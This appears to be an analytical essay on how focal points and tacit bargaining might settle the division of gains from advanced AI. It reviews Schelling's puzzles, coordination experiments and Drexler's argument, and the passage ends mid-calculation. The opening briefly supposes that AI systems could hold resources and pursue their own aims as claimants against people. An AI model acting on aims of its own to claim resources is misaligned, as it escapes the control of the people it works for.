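# Focal points and the division of gains from advanced AI without formal bargaining

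## Dividing a gain without negotiating

A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because it stands out and because each of them expects the others to see that it does. Thomas Schelling (1980) set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to explain how people who cannot or will not negotiate still arrive at the same meeting place, the same limit on a war or the same division of a prize. The idea is also relevant to the wealth that advanced artificial intelligence may create, because the people and institutions with a claim to that wealth may never negotiate how to divide it.

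"AI gains" here means the added income, wealth and resources that advanced AI may produce. The most visible claimants are rival states, above all the United States and China. Within each country, an AI company and the public also have to divide the gains, since the public can tax the company's profits, regulate its products or seek to own part of it. More speculatively, people and AI systems might have to divide gains if some of those systems came to hold resources or pursue their own aims.

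The parties may do much of this dividing through their actions. For example, a government might tax AI profits, a company might pledge part of its earnings to the public or move its next investment to a country with lower taxes, and a state might withhold chips that a rival needs. With each action, a party claims or concedes a share, and the others respond with their own actions. This is called tacit bargaining, in which parties who all want some agreement but prefer different ones settle a division without communicating.

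Talks between the United States and China in late 2026 were the closest thing to a forum for the largest claimants, but according to public accounts they did not cover how to share the gains from AI. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", which both leaders had agreed to use as the term for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". Discussion of benefits could include how to share them, but exchanging views would not itself divide them, and the White House science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift toward global governance. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) relays the Chinese account, which dealt with preventing the misuse and abuse of AI.

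The November meeting in Shenzhen followed the same pattern. The leaders discussed "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, about $60 billion of tariff reductions and Chinese purchases of American farm products, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Just before the meeting, Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted among the strains on the truce. Washington imposed those limits by itself, and they arguably matter more for the division of AI gains than anything the leaders announced, because they affect how much AI China can build.

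A wider forum does not seem close either. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected global regulation of AI that same week. A deal between two governments would also leave out most of the claimants. China alone formed AI partnerships with 28 other nations in July 2026, according to Asia Times.

### The Nash demand game

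The Nash demand game shows why self-interest alone does not predict how such a division will come out. Two parties have 100 units to divide, and each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it demanded. If they add up to more, both get nothing. This is the game's no-deal outcome, meaning what each party has if they fail to agree.

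Suppose A demands 70 and B demands 30. If A demands 71 instead, the demands total 101, more than the 100 available, and A gets nothing. If A demands 69, it gets 69. B likewise gets nothing if it demands 31 and loses a unit if it demands 29. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only its own demand.

The same argument works for numbers other than 70. For any x from 0 to 100, if A demands x and B demands 100 − x, the pair is an equilibrium, because either side would break the deal by demanding more and would gain nothing by demanding less. In whole units there are 101 of these equilibria, from everything for B to everything for A. There is one further equilibrium, in which both demand all 100. Each gets nothing, and neither can do better by lowering its demand alone. Each side's best demand is 100 minus whatever the other will demand, so each has to guess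 what the other will guess.

Schelling argued that rationality alone does not require a 50–50 split, even when the two parties are in identical positions. Nash and the economist John Harsanyi had both built symmetry into their theories of bargaining. Harsanyi argued that a rational bargainer will not expect an equally rational opponent to concede more than he would concede himself in the same position. Schelling thought this assumed what it was meant to prove. He imagined two people who readily agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. B expected A to hold out for $80, A knew that B expected it, and both were right. An observer can say that B made a mistake only by having already made symmetry part of the definition of rationality.

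Schelling granted that the two people need some way to choose the same division. Counting to the nearest penny, there are 9,999 ways to split $100 that leave each person something, and two people who picked at random would almost never match, so they need a clue that both can see. Symmetry is one clue, and it may be the only one in a game stripped of all other detail, but real situations have many others.

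### Schelling's answer

Schelling began with cases in which nobody's interests conflict. In one, two strangers must meet in New York City without communicating or having agreed on a place, and each must decide where to go and when. This is a pure coordination game, in which the players need to make the same choice but do not care which one. More than half of the people Schelling asked chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Meeting at the station was worth no more than meeting anywhere else, but the station was salient, meaning that it stood out to the parties. Salience depends on who the parties are. Schelling's respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, and he suspected that their answer reflected where they lived.

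A conspicuous option helps people coordinate only if no other option is conspicuous in the same way. One of Schelling's map puzzles asked players to find each other in an area with many crossroads but only one house. Eleven players went to the house, so any two of them would have met. The four who went to a crossroads each chose a different one.

Schelling's problem of two army commanders adds a conflict of interest. Each wants to occupy as much territory as he can, but both want to avoid a battle. Without communicating, each orders his troops to a line on the map. The armies fight if the lines overlap, and also if they leave an appreciable gap, because that position is unstable. To keep the peace, the commanders must choose the same line. The map shows a river, and more than three in five of the people playing each side drew their line exactly along it. The other 15 drew 14 different lines.

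The river may well leave one commander with the poorer land, but he accepts it as the boundary because he can think of no other line where he could count on his opponent to stop. Schelling expresses this with the rhetorical question "If not here, where?" A focal point is therefore an equilibrium, fair or not, that parties choose because it stands out and each expects the others to see that it does.

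Schelling also ran the demand game with $100, and 36 of 40 people claimed $50. He got a different result from a problem with almost the same structure. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must together pay $25 in tax, and each writes down the share he will pay. Each pays what he wrote if the shares cover the bill, and the full $25 if they fall short. This amounts to dividing a $25 refund, so people could again have chosen an equal split. Yet 5 of the 6 people in the richer role chose to pay $15 and 7 of the 10 in the poorer role chose $10, in proportion to income. When Schelling added family size and spending habits to the question, most people chose an equal split.

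Describing a problem differently can therefore change its focal point even when the sums at stake are the same. Schelling applied this to committees that share out costs, whose members are already somewhat constrained once their terms of reference use the word "dues" or "taxes". Something similar could hold for AI gains. Calling them a dividend for citizens would probably bring a different split to mind than calling them a return on investment.

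All of this rests on what Schelling called an unscientific sample. Later experimenters, using real money, confirmed his results for pure coordination but found that people coordinate much less well when their interests conflict.

### Two kinds of focal point

The river stands out for a different reason than the equal split of $100 does. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) calls a focal point payoff-based when it stands out because of how much each player gets, as with an equal split or the option with the largest total. A focal point is label-based when it stands out because of names, positions or history that don't affect the payoffs. The paper's example is a game with two possible agreements, each favoring a different player, in which the experimenter calls one player "King" and the other "Duke". These names don't change what either player earns,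 but they may suggest that the King should get the larger share.

An equal split on its own is weak evidence that focal points are at work, because people who choose 50–50 may also dislike inequality, feel guilty about taking more or be following a social norm. Hardly anyone cares about rivers or the word "King" for their own sake, so when a label like these changes the outcome, coordination is the likelier explanation. For AI gains, equal shares for every person would be a payoff-based focal point, while a division that copied the terms of an older, unrelated treaty would be a label-based one.

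### When the parties can talk

Schelling argued that clues of this sort keep much of their force even when people can speak to each other, and he gave two reasons.

The first concerns concessions. Most negotiations have an acceptable range, meaning the divisions that every party prefers to no deal. Within it, each side would concede rather than lose the agreement and suspects the other would too, so neither has an obvious place to stand firm. A negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there, but if he retreats to 49, he seems likely to keep conceding.

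The second reason is an argument about deadlines. Two people may talk as much as they like until a bell rings at midnight. Each keeps a current offer on record, and at the bell a referee compares the two. Compatible offers pay out; incompatible ones pay nothing. The argument then runs:

1. Changing an offer takes some time, however little, so there is a last moment at which either person can begin to change one.
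2. A change made at that moment comes too late for the other to answer, and the other is making a final choice in the same ignorance.
3. The last moment is therefore a tacit demand game, whatever the two have said before it, and both know this from the start.
4. If that tacit game has an obvious answer, either person can secure it by refusing everything else until the end. Neither can talk a rational opponent into anything worse.

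Schelling explained why talking usually matters, despite the preceding argument that it is idle. The tacit game may have no obvious answer, and then talk can supply one. Suppose the prize is 100 separate objects of equal value, and the two people must name exactly who gets which. If one has listed the 80 objects she wants and the other has merely said no, her list is the only complete proposal when the bell is about to ring. Commitment can also override the argument. If the room has a turnstile that lets people out but not back in, whoever first makes a standing offer and walks out forces the other to take it or get nothing.

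The penalty for disagreement also matters. Schelling considered a version in which the parties lose only the part of the prize that both have claimed. Neither then has any reason to claim less than everything, so in the only equilibrium both get nothing. This seems to me the biggest difficulty in applying the model to AI gains. Focal points can restrain claims only where overclaiming also puts the undisputed part at risk, as it might by setting off a trade war.

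Experiments with real-time bargaining support Schelling only in part. Isoni and colleagues describe one in which pairs had 90 seconds to divide valuable discs on a screen, with each player seeing the other's claims as they changed. Players first made sure that little went unclaimed, then kept their earnings as equal as they could. Labels, here how close each disc lay to a player's base, influenced only who got the larger share when several such agreements were possible. Focal points based on payoffs seem to keep their influence better than those based on labels when players can communicate.

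Bargaining over the gains from AI is only partly tacit. Governments announce taxes and export limits, companies publish pledges, and heads of state meet, though they have so far talked about other things. But the parties have no talks that include all of them and can produce a binding agreement. They also share no deadline, so the deadline argument applies at most to single decisions that are hard to reverse.

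One of Schelling's puzzles may be the most useful for that middle ground. Two players win prizes if they choose the same letter from a list of five, and neither knows what the letters are worth to the other. One player proposes R, his own best letter, and the referee then cuts off all communication. Of the 8 people in the proposer's role, 5 chose R, as did 8 of the 9 in the other role. Nobody had accepted the proposal, but it was the only one. A public pledge about AI gains could work in the same way, and a party might do well to make one early. But Schelling added the condition that no rival proposal confuses the signal, which will be hard to meet with so many governments and companies making statements.

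## How parties find the same answer, and how conflicting interests disrupt it

People easily find focal points in pure coordination games, as the survey by Isoni and colleagues confirms, but it is harder to establish how they do it. Someone trying to match a stranger's choice could pick what she likes, what she expects the stranger to like, or whatever seems most useful for matching.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden separated these possibilities in 1994 by setting different tasks with the same list. Some people pick any item and then guess what somebody else picked, while others try to choose the same item as a partner. Bardsley and colleagues used this method in the Netherlands and England in 2010, and Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) recount the results in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. Dutch participants saw Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17 per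 cent guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when they were trying to match, presumably because it is the only city on the list that isn't a capital. English participants saw Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and most went for the favorite, Paris, which 51 per cent guessed and 61 per cent chose when trying to match. Either method works if everyone uses it, but a player looking for the odd one out will often fail to match a player looking for the most popular city.

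### The coordination index

Experimenters measure success with a coordination index, which is the chance that two people drawn at random from the group made the same choice. If m of N people choose a given option, the chance that both members of a random pair chose it is m(m − 1) / [N(N − 1)]. The index is the sum of these chances over all options. In a large group, it is close to the sum of the squared shares of people choosing each option.

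The index rises slowly at first as choices concentrate on one option. With two options, a 50:50 split gives 0.50, a 60:40 split gives 0.52 and an 80:20 split gives 0.68. To see why, suppose a fraction f of players follow some cue and the rest choose at random. Two followers always match, and any other pair matches half the time, so the index is (1 + f²)/2. Even if half the players follow the cue, a random pair matches only 62.5 per cent of the time.

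With more options, chance alone produces fewer matches. Bardsley and colleagues therefore multiplied the index by the number of options, so that 1 means no better than chance. Gneezy and Rottenstreich used this version to study what happens when several options are well known. They offered students in San Diego $5 for matching a partner's choice among two American presidents and a Chinese city. When the options were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, all fairly obscure, 64 per cent chose the city and the index was 1.41. When the options were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, choices spread almost evenly and the index fell to 0.98. The students didn't coordinate on Shanghai as the odd one out, even though 92 per cent named it when the task was to find the item that differed from the others.

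Gains from advanced AI could be divided equally, by population or by economic output. All three principles are familiar, and a party can easily think of reasons why others would choose any of them.

### Level-k reasoning

Economists have two main accounts of how players decide. In one, level-k reasoning, a player assumes that the opponent thinks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the best reply. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) presents the version most relevant here.

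It is easiest to follow in a battle of the sexes game, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so. If A and B both choose X, A gets $6 and B gets $5. If both choose Y, A gets $5 and B gets $6. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. The reasoning then runs:

1. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent and goes for the larger payoff. A chooses X and B chooses Y.
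2. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent. A expects Y and so chooses Y, while B expects X and so chooses X.
3. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent. A expects X and so chooses X, while B expects Y and so chooses Y.
4. Each further level reverses the choice again.

Two players match only if one is at an odd level of reasoning and the other at an even one, so players at the same level never match. If a share q of players choose the option that favors them, a random pair matches with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. Players who try to outguess each other therefore do no better than if they had tossed coins, and often do worse.

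The same kind of reasoning helps players coordinate when the payoffs are equal. A level-0 player then has no larger payoff to pursue, so they lean toward the option with the more striking label. A level-1 player expects this and chooses the same option, as do players at all higher levels.

### Team reasoning

The other account, team reasoning, is closer to Schelling's own. A team reasoner asks which rule would serve both parties best if both followed it, and then follows that rule. In the game above, suppose X is the more striking label. Both players can find the rule "choose X", and following it guarantees a match, whereas "choose the option you prefer" guarantees a mismatch. A team reasoner therefore chooses X even if she is the one who gets $5.

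Team reasoning and level-k reasoning give the same predictions about pure coordination but different ones when interests conflict. A small conflict of interest would not change the power of a label if everybody used team reasoning, whereas any conflict would eliminate that power if everybody used level-k reasoning.

Michael Bacharach, who developed much of the theory, thought that people reason as a team only when they identify with a group that includes the other player. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) lists conditions he thought would encourage this, including belonging to the same social group, having a common fate, meeting face to face and hearing words like "we" and "our".

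### A test with three options

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tested the two accounts against each other by removing the labels and varying only the payoffs. At the University of Trento, 126 students played 18 games without learning any results until the end. In each game, a student saw three circles, each showing what "you" and "the other" would receive if both players chose it. If they chose different circles, neither earned anything.

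In one game the three circles paid (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 8) euros, with the first player's payoff listed first. The first two circles are mirror images, and nothing both players can see makes either one the obvious choice. If both players aim for one of the first two, they match only half the time and earn €4.75 each on average. If they both choose the third, they get €9 and €8 for certain, so a team reasoner should choose it. A level-k reasoner should never choose the third circle, because each player's best payoff is in one of the first two and each further step of reasoning only switches between those two.

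Just 5.6 per cent chose the third circle. Faillo and colleagues also ran the game with a third circle that paid (9, 9), which gave the second player one more euro and changed nothing else. This time 69 per cent chose it, although neither theory says that the extra euro should matter. Other games in the experiment show a similar sensitivity to equality:

| First two options | Third option | Chose the third |
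|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 8) | 5.6% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 9) | 69.0% |
| (11, 9) and (9, 11) | (10, 10) | 88.9% |
| (12, 9) and (9, 12) | (11, 10) | 69.0% |
| (11, 10) and (10, 11) | (12, 9) | 19.8% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 9) | 13.5% |

Many people chose the third option when it was more equal than the alternatives, even if it wasn't perfectly equal, as with (11, 10). They avoided it when it was the most unequal of the three. Ordinary inequality aversion can't explain this well. To choose (9, 9) for that reason alone, a player would have to prefer it to getting 10 while the other got 9, so she would have to be willing to give up a euro just to make the payoffs equal.

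The last row shows a limit to people's skill at coordinating. The first two options each pay everyone €10, but no label separates them, so people who aim for one of them earn €5 on average. If everyone chooses the third option, they earn a certain €9, yet only 13.5 per cent chose it. Faillo and colleagues suggest that some people fail to see that an option worse than both of the others can still be the best choice. In similar games with four identical options worth 10 and one worth 9, large majorities in Bardsley's Amsterdam experiment chose the option worth 9, while people in Nottingham spread their choices almost evenly over all five.

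Team reasoning correctly predicted whether more or fewer than a third of players would choose the third option in 11 of the 18 games. Level-k reasoning did so in 12, and both failed in two. Most students behaved like team reasoners in some games and like level-k reasoners in others, so the situation seems to determine which kind of reasoning people use. This suggests that when parties divide the gains from AI, the wording and structure of the choice could matter as much as the character of the parties.

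### Ten cents

Crawford and colleagues showed that even a slight conflict of interest can disrupt coordination. Pairs of players tried to choose the same option, X or Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, giving randomly formed pairs an expected match rate of 64 per cent. In another version, X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y reversed the amounts. The expected match rate fell to 38 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected if players chose by tossing a coin.

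Players who stood to gain the extra ten cents from X chose it less often than their partners did, so greed doesn't explain the failures. If about three quarters of the players on each side deferred to the other, the formula 2q(1 − q) would give a matching rate of 38 per cent. When the larger payoff rose to $6 and then to $10, most players chose their own preferred option instead, and the expected rates were 46 and 47 per cent. Pairs failed at every size of gap, because both players gave way when it was small and both held out when it was large.

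The label was still as noticeable as before. In another version at the University of Chicago, the options were the Sears Tower, then the city's best-known skyscraper, and the AT&T Building. Faillo and colleagues point out that the Sears Tower stands out just as much when the payoffs differ slightly. People notice it and then reason about something else. This version is weaker evidence than the rest because students only had to imagine playing, according to the instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's web appendix.

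Choices alone can't show how players reasoned, so van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, put 142 German students in teams of two and had each send their teammate a proposed choice and a written argument for it. A computer then picked one teammate's final decision for the team, so a good argument was the only way to influence a teammate. When payoffs were equal, many messages showed team reasoning. One student recommended a slice of a pie chart because its unique color "provides us with an opportunity to coordinate with the other team". When payoffs were unequal, most messages started from which option each team would want.

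Two of those messages show how outguessing goes wrong, since it works only if the other team stops reasoning one step earlier. One student proposed taking the worse option, expecting the other team to take its best one, and hoped that the others did not "think as laterally as we do". Another, with four euro cents at stake, wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in", assumed that the other team would think so too, and so went for the better payoff.

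### Discs on a table

Crawford's players had to choose the same thing, but in a real division each party usually claims a different part, and conflict arises if both want the same piece. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game closer to this in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*. Two players see a nine-by-nine grid with a base for each of them and some discs worth money. Without communicating, each claims whichever discs she wants. Both keep what they claimed unless they claim any of the same discs, in which case both get nothing.

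In the simplest games there are two discs. In some, one disc lies nearer to each base, so the layout suggests that each player should take the nearer one. In the controls, both discs lie equally far from both bases. The money is the same either way. The results below give efficiency, meaning the players' expected earnings as a share of all the money on the table:

| Values of the two discs | With the cue | Without the cue | Difference |
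|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 points |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 16.2 points |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 5.7 points |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 points |

The last difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The cue works best when players don't care which option it favors, still helps considerably when one side loses slightly by following it, and has almost no effect when one side would get ten times as much as the other. Where it works, it also produces systematically unequal earnings, as Schelling expected, because players accept the smaller disc when it is the one on their side.

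These results are less favourable to Schelling than he would have liked, but more favourable than Crawford's. At payoffs of 6 and 5, matching X with X succeeded 46 per cent of the time, while claiming discs yielded 64.8 per cent efficiency, which in a game with two discs is nearly the same as the rate of agreement. The difference in results probably has more than one cause.

Nearness links a particular person to a particular object, so both players can use it to work out who should have what, whereas the letter X gives them no basis for deciding who should have more. Players also know nearness from ordinary life, where people commonly treat what is next to them as theirs. A matching game, by contrast, displays two complete payoff distributions side by side, and the most visible difference between them is which player gets more.

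Claiming also lets a player hold back. In games with four or eight discs, people could avoid a clash by not claiming the discs near the middle, and cues raised agreement substantially in those games too. Some direct evidence suggests that the freedom to choose how many discs to claim matters. When the experimenters made players claim exactly one disc, players favored the nearer disc somewhat less, even though sensible players would have claimed one disc anyway.

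Governments could divide AI gains in either form. Agreeing on one of several rival treaty texts is a matching problem, and everyone can see who would win under each text. If each government taxes the data centers and AI profits within its own borders, it is claiming things that already have some connection to it. The experiments give a reason to expect fewer clashes under the second arrangement, though some would remain where several countries have a plausible connection to the same profits.

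### Inequality or conflict?

In a battle of the sexes game, whoever gives way ends up with less than the other player. People might be upset by this inequality or by the dispute over who gets the better deal. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated the two in 2020 with what they called the pizza night game. A couple who cannot contact each other must meet for dinner at one of two pizza places. The woman loves pizza and the man merely tolerates it, so she will enjoy the evening more wherever they meet, and both know this. Neither has a reason to prefer one restaurant over the other.

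With discs and money, the same person received the larger payoff in either possible agreement. Isoni and colleagues report that these players agreed less often than in pure coordination games but more often than in battle of the sexes games, even when the payoffs were as unequal as 17 to 4. Inequality therefore explains some of the reduction in agreement, but conflict over who gets the larger payoff explains most of it.

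The finding bears on the common worry that any division of AI gains would be too lopsided for the poorer side to accept. If the United States, for example, came out ahead under every possible division, its lead alone would not stop the parties from settling on one. They would find it harder to choose between divisions that favor different countries, even if those divisions were less lopsided.

### Hiding the conflict

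Players in these experiments usually know exactly what each outcome is worth to both sides. Real negotiators rarely do. Isoni and colleagues expected this uncertainty to help players coordinate, because people who can't tell whether their interests conflict might pay more attention to the cue.

The experimenters gave each disc two values, one for each player, and ran the game with 118 students at the University of East Anglia. With equal values and a nearness cue, a random pair avoided a clash 80 per cent of the time. With a known conflict over discs worth £10 and £11, the figure was 58 per cent, and with a much wider gap it was 52 per cent. Success did not improve when the experimenters hid the other player's values, so that neither student knew whether the other wanted the same disc. It was 52 per cent with the small gap and 51 per cent with the wide one.

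The students' own values couldn't help them coordinate, because the other side couldn't see those values, but students acted on them anyway. With the wide gap, 82 per cent of those who claimed a single disc took the one worth more to them. When the experimenters hid all the values, including each player's own, success rose to 64 and 62 per cent. That was still well below 80 per cent, so just knowing that a conflict might exist seems to reduce coordination somewhat.

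This is discouraging for dividing AI gains without bargaining, because governments and companies will often know roughly what a division is worth to them but have a poor idea of what it is worth to others. In the experiment, players with that kind of knowledge coordinated hardly better than chance.

### What strengthens a cue

Larger stakes don't seem to help when interests conflict, at least within the range that laboratories can afford. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, repeated Crawford's games with all payoffs divided by ten and with all payoffs tripled. Larger sums made players more likely to choose the salient option when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. Multiplying every payoff by the same number increases both what players lose by failing to agree and what one side gives up by deferring,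 so this experiment cannot show what would happen if only the loss from failing to agree grew.

Making the cue more conspicuous has worked better. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) showed players a pie with one red slice and varied the number of white ones. Players chose the red slice about 20 per cent more often when it stood out among ten white slices than when it was beside only one. The increase was about the same whether or not the players' interests conflicted, although they still chose the red slice less often overall when they did. Neither level-k theory nor team reasoning had predicted the increase, since both imply that making an already conspicuous label stand out more should not change players' choices.

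But making the red slice more conspicuous mostly had no effect when the possible outcomes also differed in how unequal they were or in how much they paid in total. Proposals for sharing AI gains will nearly always differ in those ways, so a government can't count on publicity alone to make its preferred division focal.

In a further experiment, each player saw all four kinds of pie, and players chose the red slice more often in almost every game, including those where it had only one white slice beside it. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think people learned to use the color where it was obvious and then did the same where it was less obvious. Similarly, the parties might be better prepared for a hard question if they first settled an easier one by a conspicuous rule.

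Cues about the players can be stronger than cues about the options. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and coauthors in which agreement gave one player 600 points and the other 200. With no cue, pairs reached the outcome that favored one player, Row, 19 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 62 per cent when Row moved first, even though the other player did not learn Row's choice and so nothing of strategic importance had changed. When Row could send a message announcing a choice, without having to keep to it, the figure was 96 per cent.

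Those increases occurred with a three-to-one gap in payoffs, about the size at which nearness to a disc had nearly stopped helping players coordinate. They lend support to the point of Schelling's puzzle, in which one player proposes a letter before the line goes dead, and so to the case for an early public pledge about how to divide the gains from AI.

Cues of this kind need not be fair. In Holm's 2000 experiment in Sweden, both men and women held out for their own preferred outcome more often when they knew they were playing against a woman. As a result, mixed pairs coordinated better, at the woman's expense, while pairs of women were more likely to clash. By analogy, parties could settle on a division because everyone expects the weaker side to yield.

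Deciding in groups also helps a little. Sitzia and Zheng found in 2019 that pairs of people acting as one player chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff gap was small. In 2021, Penczynski and coauthors split each payoff into a part that both players shared and a part on which their interests conflicted. Coordination improved when the shared part was very prominent, though conflict still reduced it. Open bargaining, by contrast, weakens the effect of labels, as the 90-second version of the disc game showed.

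### When overclaiming costs less

In all of these games, the parties lose everything if their claims conflict at all. Under Schelling's gentler rule, they lose only what both have claimed. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) tested this rule on 100 people in 24 disc games.

Under this rule, level-k reasoners should claim every disc, because doing so can never leave them worse off. Team reasoners should claim compatible shares that are as equal as possible. Between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed every disc, depending on the game, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed exactly the shares that team reasoning recommends, and they tended to take the discs nearest to them.

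This is the best evidence so far that people use team reasoning when it goes against their individual interest. It weakens, but doesn't remove, the objection that focal points can restrain claims only where overclaiming puts everything at risk. A player who holds back gets nothing if the opponent claims everything. If 35 per cent of players claim everything, both members of a random pair hold back 42 per cent of the time, and if 63 per cent do, only 14 per cent of the time. Parties who expected to meet such opponents repeatedly would probably stop holding back.

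Isoni and Sugden also noticed that some players declined an advantage the layout gave them. The same thing happened in Crawford's ten-cent game, where it caused failures to coordinate. A party that forgoes its focal share out of modesty can also upset an agreement if the other side expected it to take that share.

### From students to states and companies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students who played once, anonymously, for about the price of a meal. The percentages will not carry over to governments, but the mechanism behind them is more likely to, because the cycle of outguessing does not depend on the size of the prize or on who is playing. Conflicting interests have also weakened cues across experiments in the United States, Britain and Germany that used letters, colors and discs.

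World politics differs from the laboratory in some ways that should make agreement easier. States and companies deal with each other for years and see the results of earlier choices, whereas most of these experiments withheld all feedback to study first encounters. Isoni and colleagues mention work by Agranov and Schotter in which players with only rough information about payoffs learned over repeated rounds to coordinate on the salient option. *Bargaining over communal endowments after prior interaction* reports that prior interaction alone makes people more likely to apply team reasoning to a later dispute. Cabinets and boards will also make most decisions about AI gains, and groups did slightly better than individuals.

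Bacharach's conditions suggest which parties might find the same answer. An AI company and the country where it operates share laws, a language and, to some extent, a fate. The United States and China share much less, although a common fear of losing control of AI could give them some sense of facing the same problem. No experiment here comes close to showing whether that fear would also help them divide money.

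Other differences from the laboratory make agreement harder. Players in experiments get nothing if they fail to agree, but a country with a strong AI industry would still keep a great deal, so it could turn down a focal share that a student player would have accepted. Experimenters also usually supply a single cue that players can't replace, whereas governments can promote whichever cue favors them. Isoni and colleagues list such steering among the questions researchers have yet to study.

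The disc experiments suggest that arbitrary cues are most likely to help divide AI gains when the parties' shares would be similar. A cue with no moral weight raised efficiency by a third when the payoffs were 6 and 5, but had no measurable effect when they were 10 and 1. Governments that had already accepted roughly similar shares might therefore let a border or an old formula settle the rest. But a formula is unlikely to be accepted just because it stands out if the choice of formula determines whether a country becomes the main beneficiary of AI or gets a tenth as much.

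## Whether very large gains make agreement easier

Conflict over a division depends on both the size of the shares and how much the parties value them. If a country would be almost as content with a tenth of an enormous fortune as with nine tenths, a 90:10 split would cause only mild conflict. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI could put rival states in roughly that position.

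### Drexler's argument

In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) started with two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Suppose each holds 50 of 100 units. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but a party that takes 90 per cent of the new total leaves the other with 15 units, down from 50. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that takes the same share leaves the other with 10,000 units, 200 times what it had.

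Drexler concluded that securing a reasonable share of such an expansion matters much more than enlarging that share. He also concluded that trying to take nearly everything is not worth the risk, because the others will resist and the conflict could destroy the gains. Each party therefore does best to aim for a division that the others would see as reasonably fair.

The argument applies only if the parties consider the whole expansion in a single decision, as Drexler stressed in a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The world economy has typically grown by about 3.5 per cent a year, and at that rate a thousandfold expansion takes two centuries. Governments that divided the gains year by year would have their usual disputes, each time over a slightly larger total.

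### What logarithmic utility does and does not deliver

Drexler's diagrams use logarithmic utility. Utility measures how much a party values an outcome, and if it is logarithmic, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

The table applies this to Drexler's two parties, using this report's own calculations. The middle columns show one party's change in utility from today, when it holds half. The last column shows how likely success must be for the party to gain by trying for 90 per cent instead of taking a certain even split, if failure would leave it with only today's holdings.

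| Growth of the total | With 50% | With 90% | With 10% | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 41% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 92% |

Moving from a 50 to a 90 per cent share adds about 0.59 to a party's logarithmic utility in every row. This is the natural logarithm of 1.8, because 90 per cent is 1.8 times 50 per cent whatever the total. The party therefore wants the larger share just as much after a thousandfold expansion as it did before. But as the total grows, the extra utility falls from 145 per cent of the gain from an even split to less than 9 per cent.

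Logarithmic utility therefore discourages a grab only to the extent that the grab risks the rest of the gain. If failure merely returned the parties to an even split, a grab would be worth trying however small the chance of success and however large the gain. Schelling's gentler rule, under which parties lose only what both have claimed, had the same problem.

Drexler recognized that a logarithmic measure of value is not enough to support his argument. In a footnote to the 2024 article, he observed that most people would be much keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, although the formula values the two equally. He inferred that an outcome's value depends on the position from which a person views it.

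Another formula that can capture the same intuition sets utility at −1/x, where x is a party's resources as a multiple of what it has today. Raising a party's share from 50 to 90 per cent then adds 0.30 to its utility when the total grows by half, but less than 0.001 when the total grows a thousandfold. The strong form of Drexler's argument holds only for parties that, like these, approach a point where they have enough. That seems plausible for a person's consumption but is less obvious for a state, which also uses resources to keep up with other states.

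### A race with one winner

Drexler's parties start from what they hold today, but a government in an AI race might compare a proposed division with its chances of winning. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through such a case in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side has an even chance, and both know it. The calculation takes four steps:

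1. Utility is the logarithm of resources to base 10, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0.
2. At even odds, the race is worth 2 on average.
3. A utility of 2 corresponds to 100 units, so each side would be equally happy with the race or with a guaranteed 100 units.
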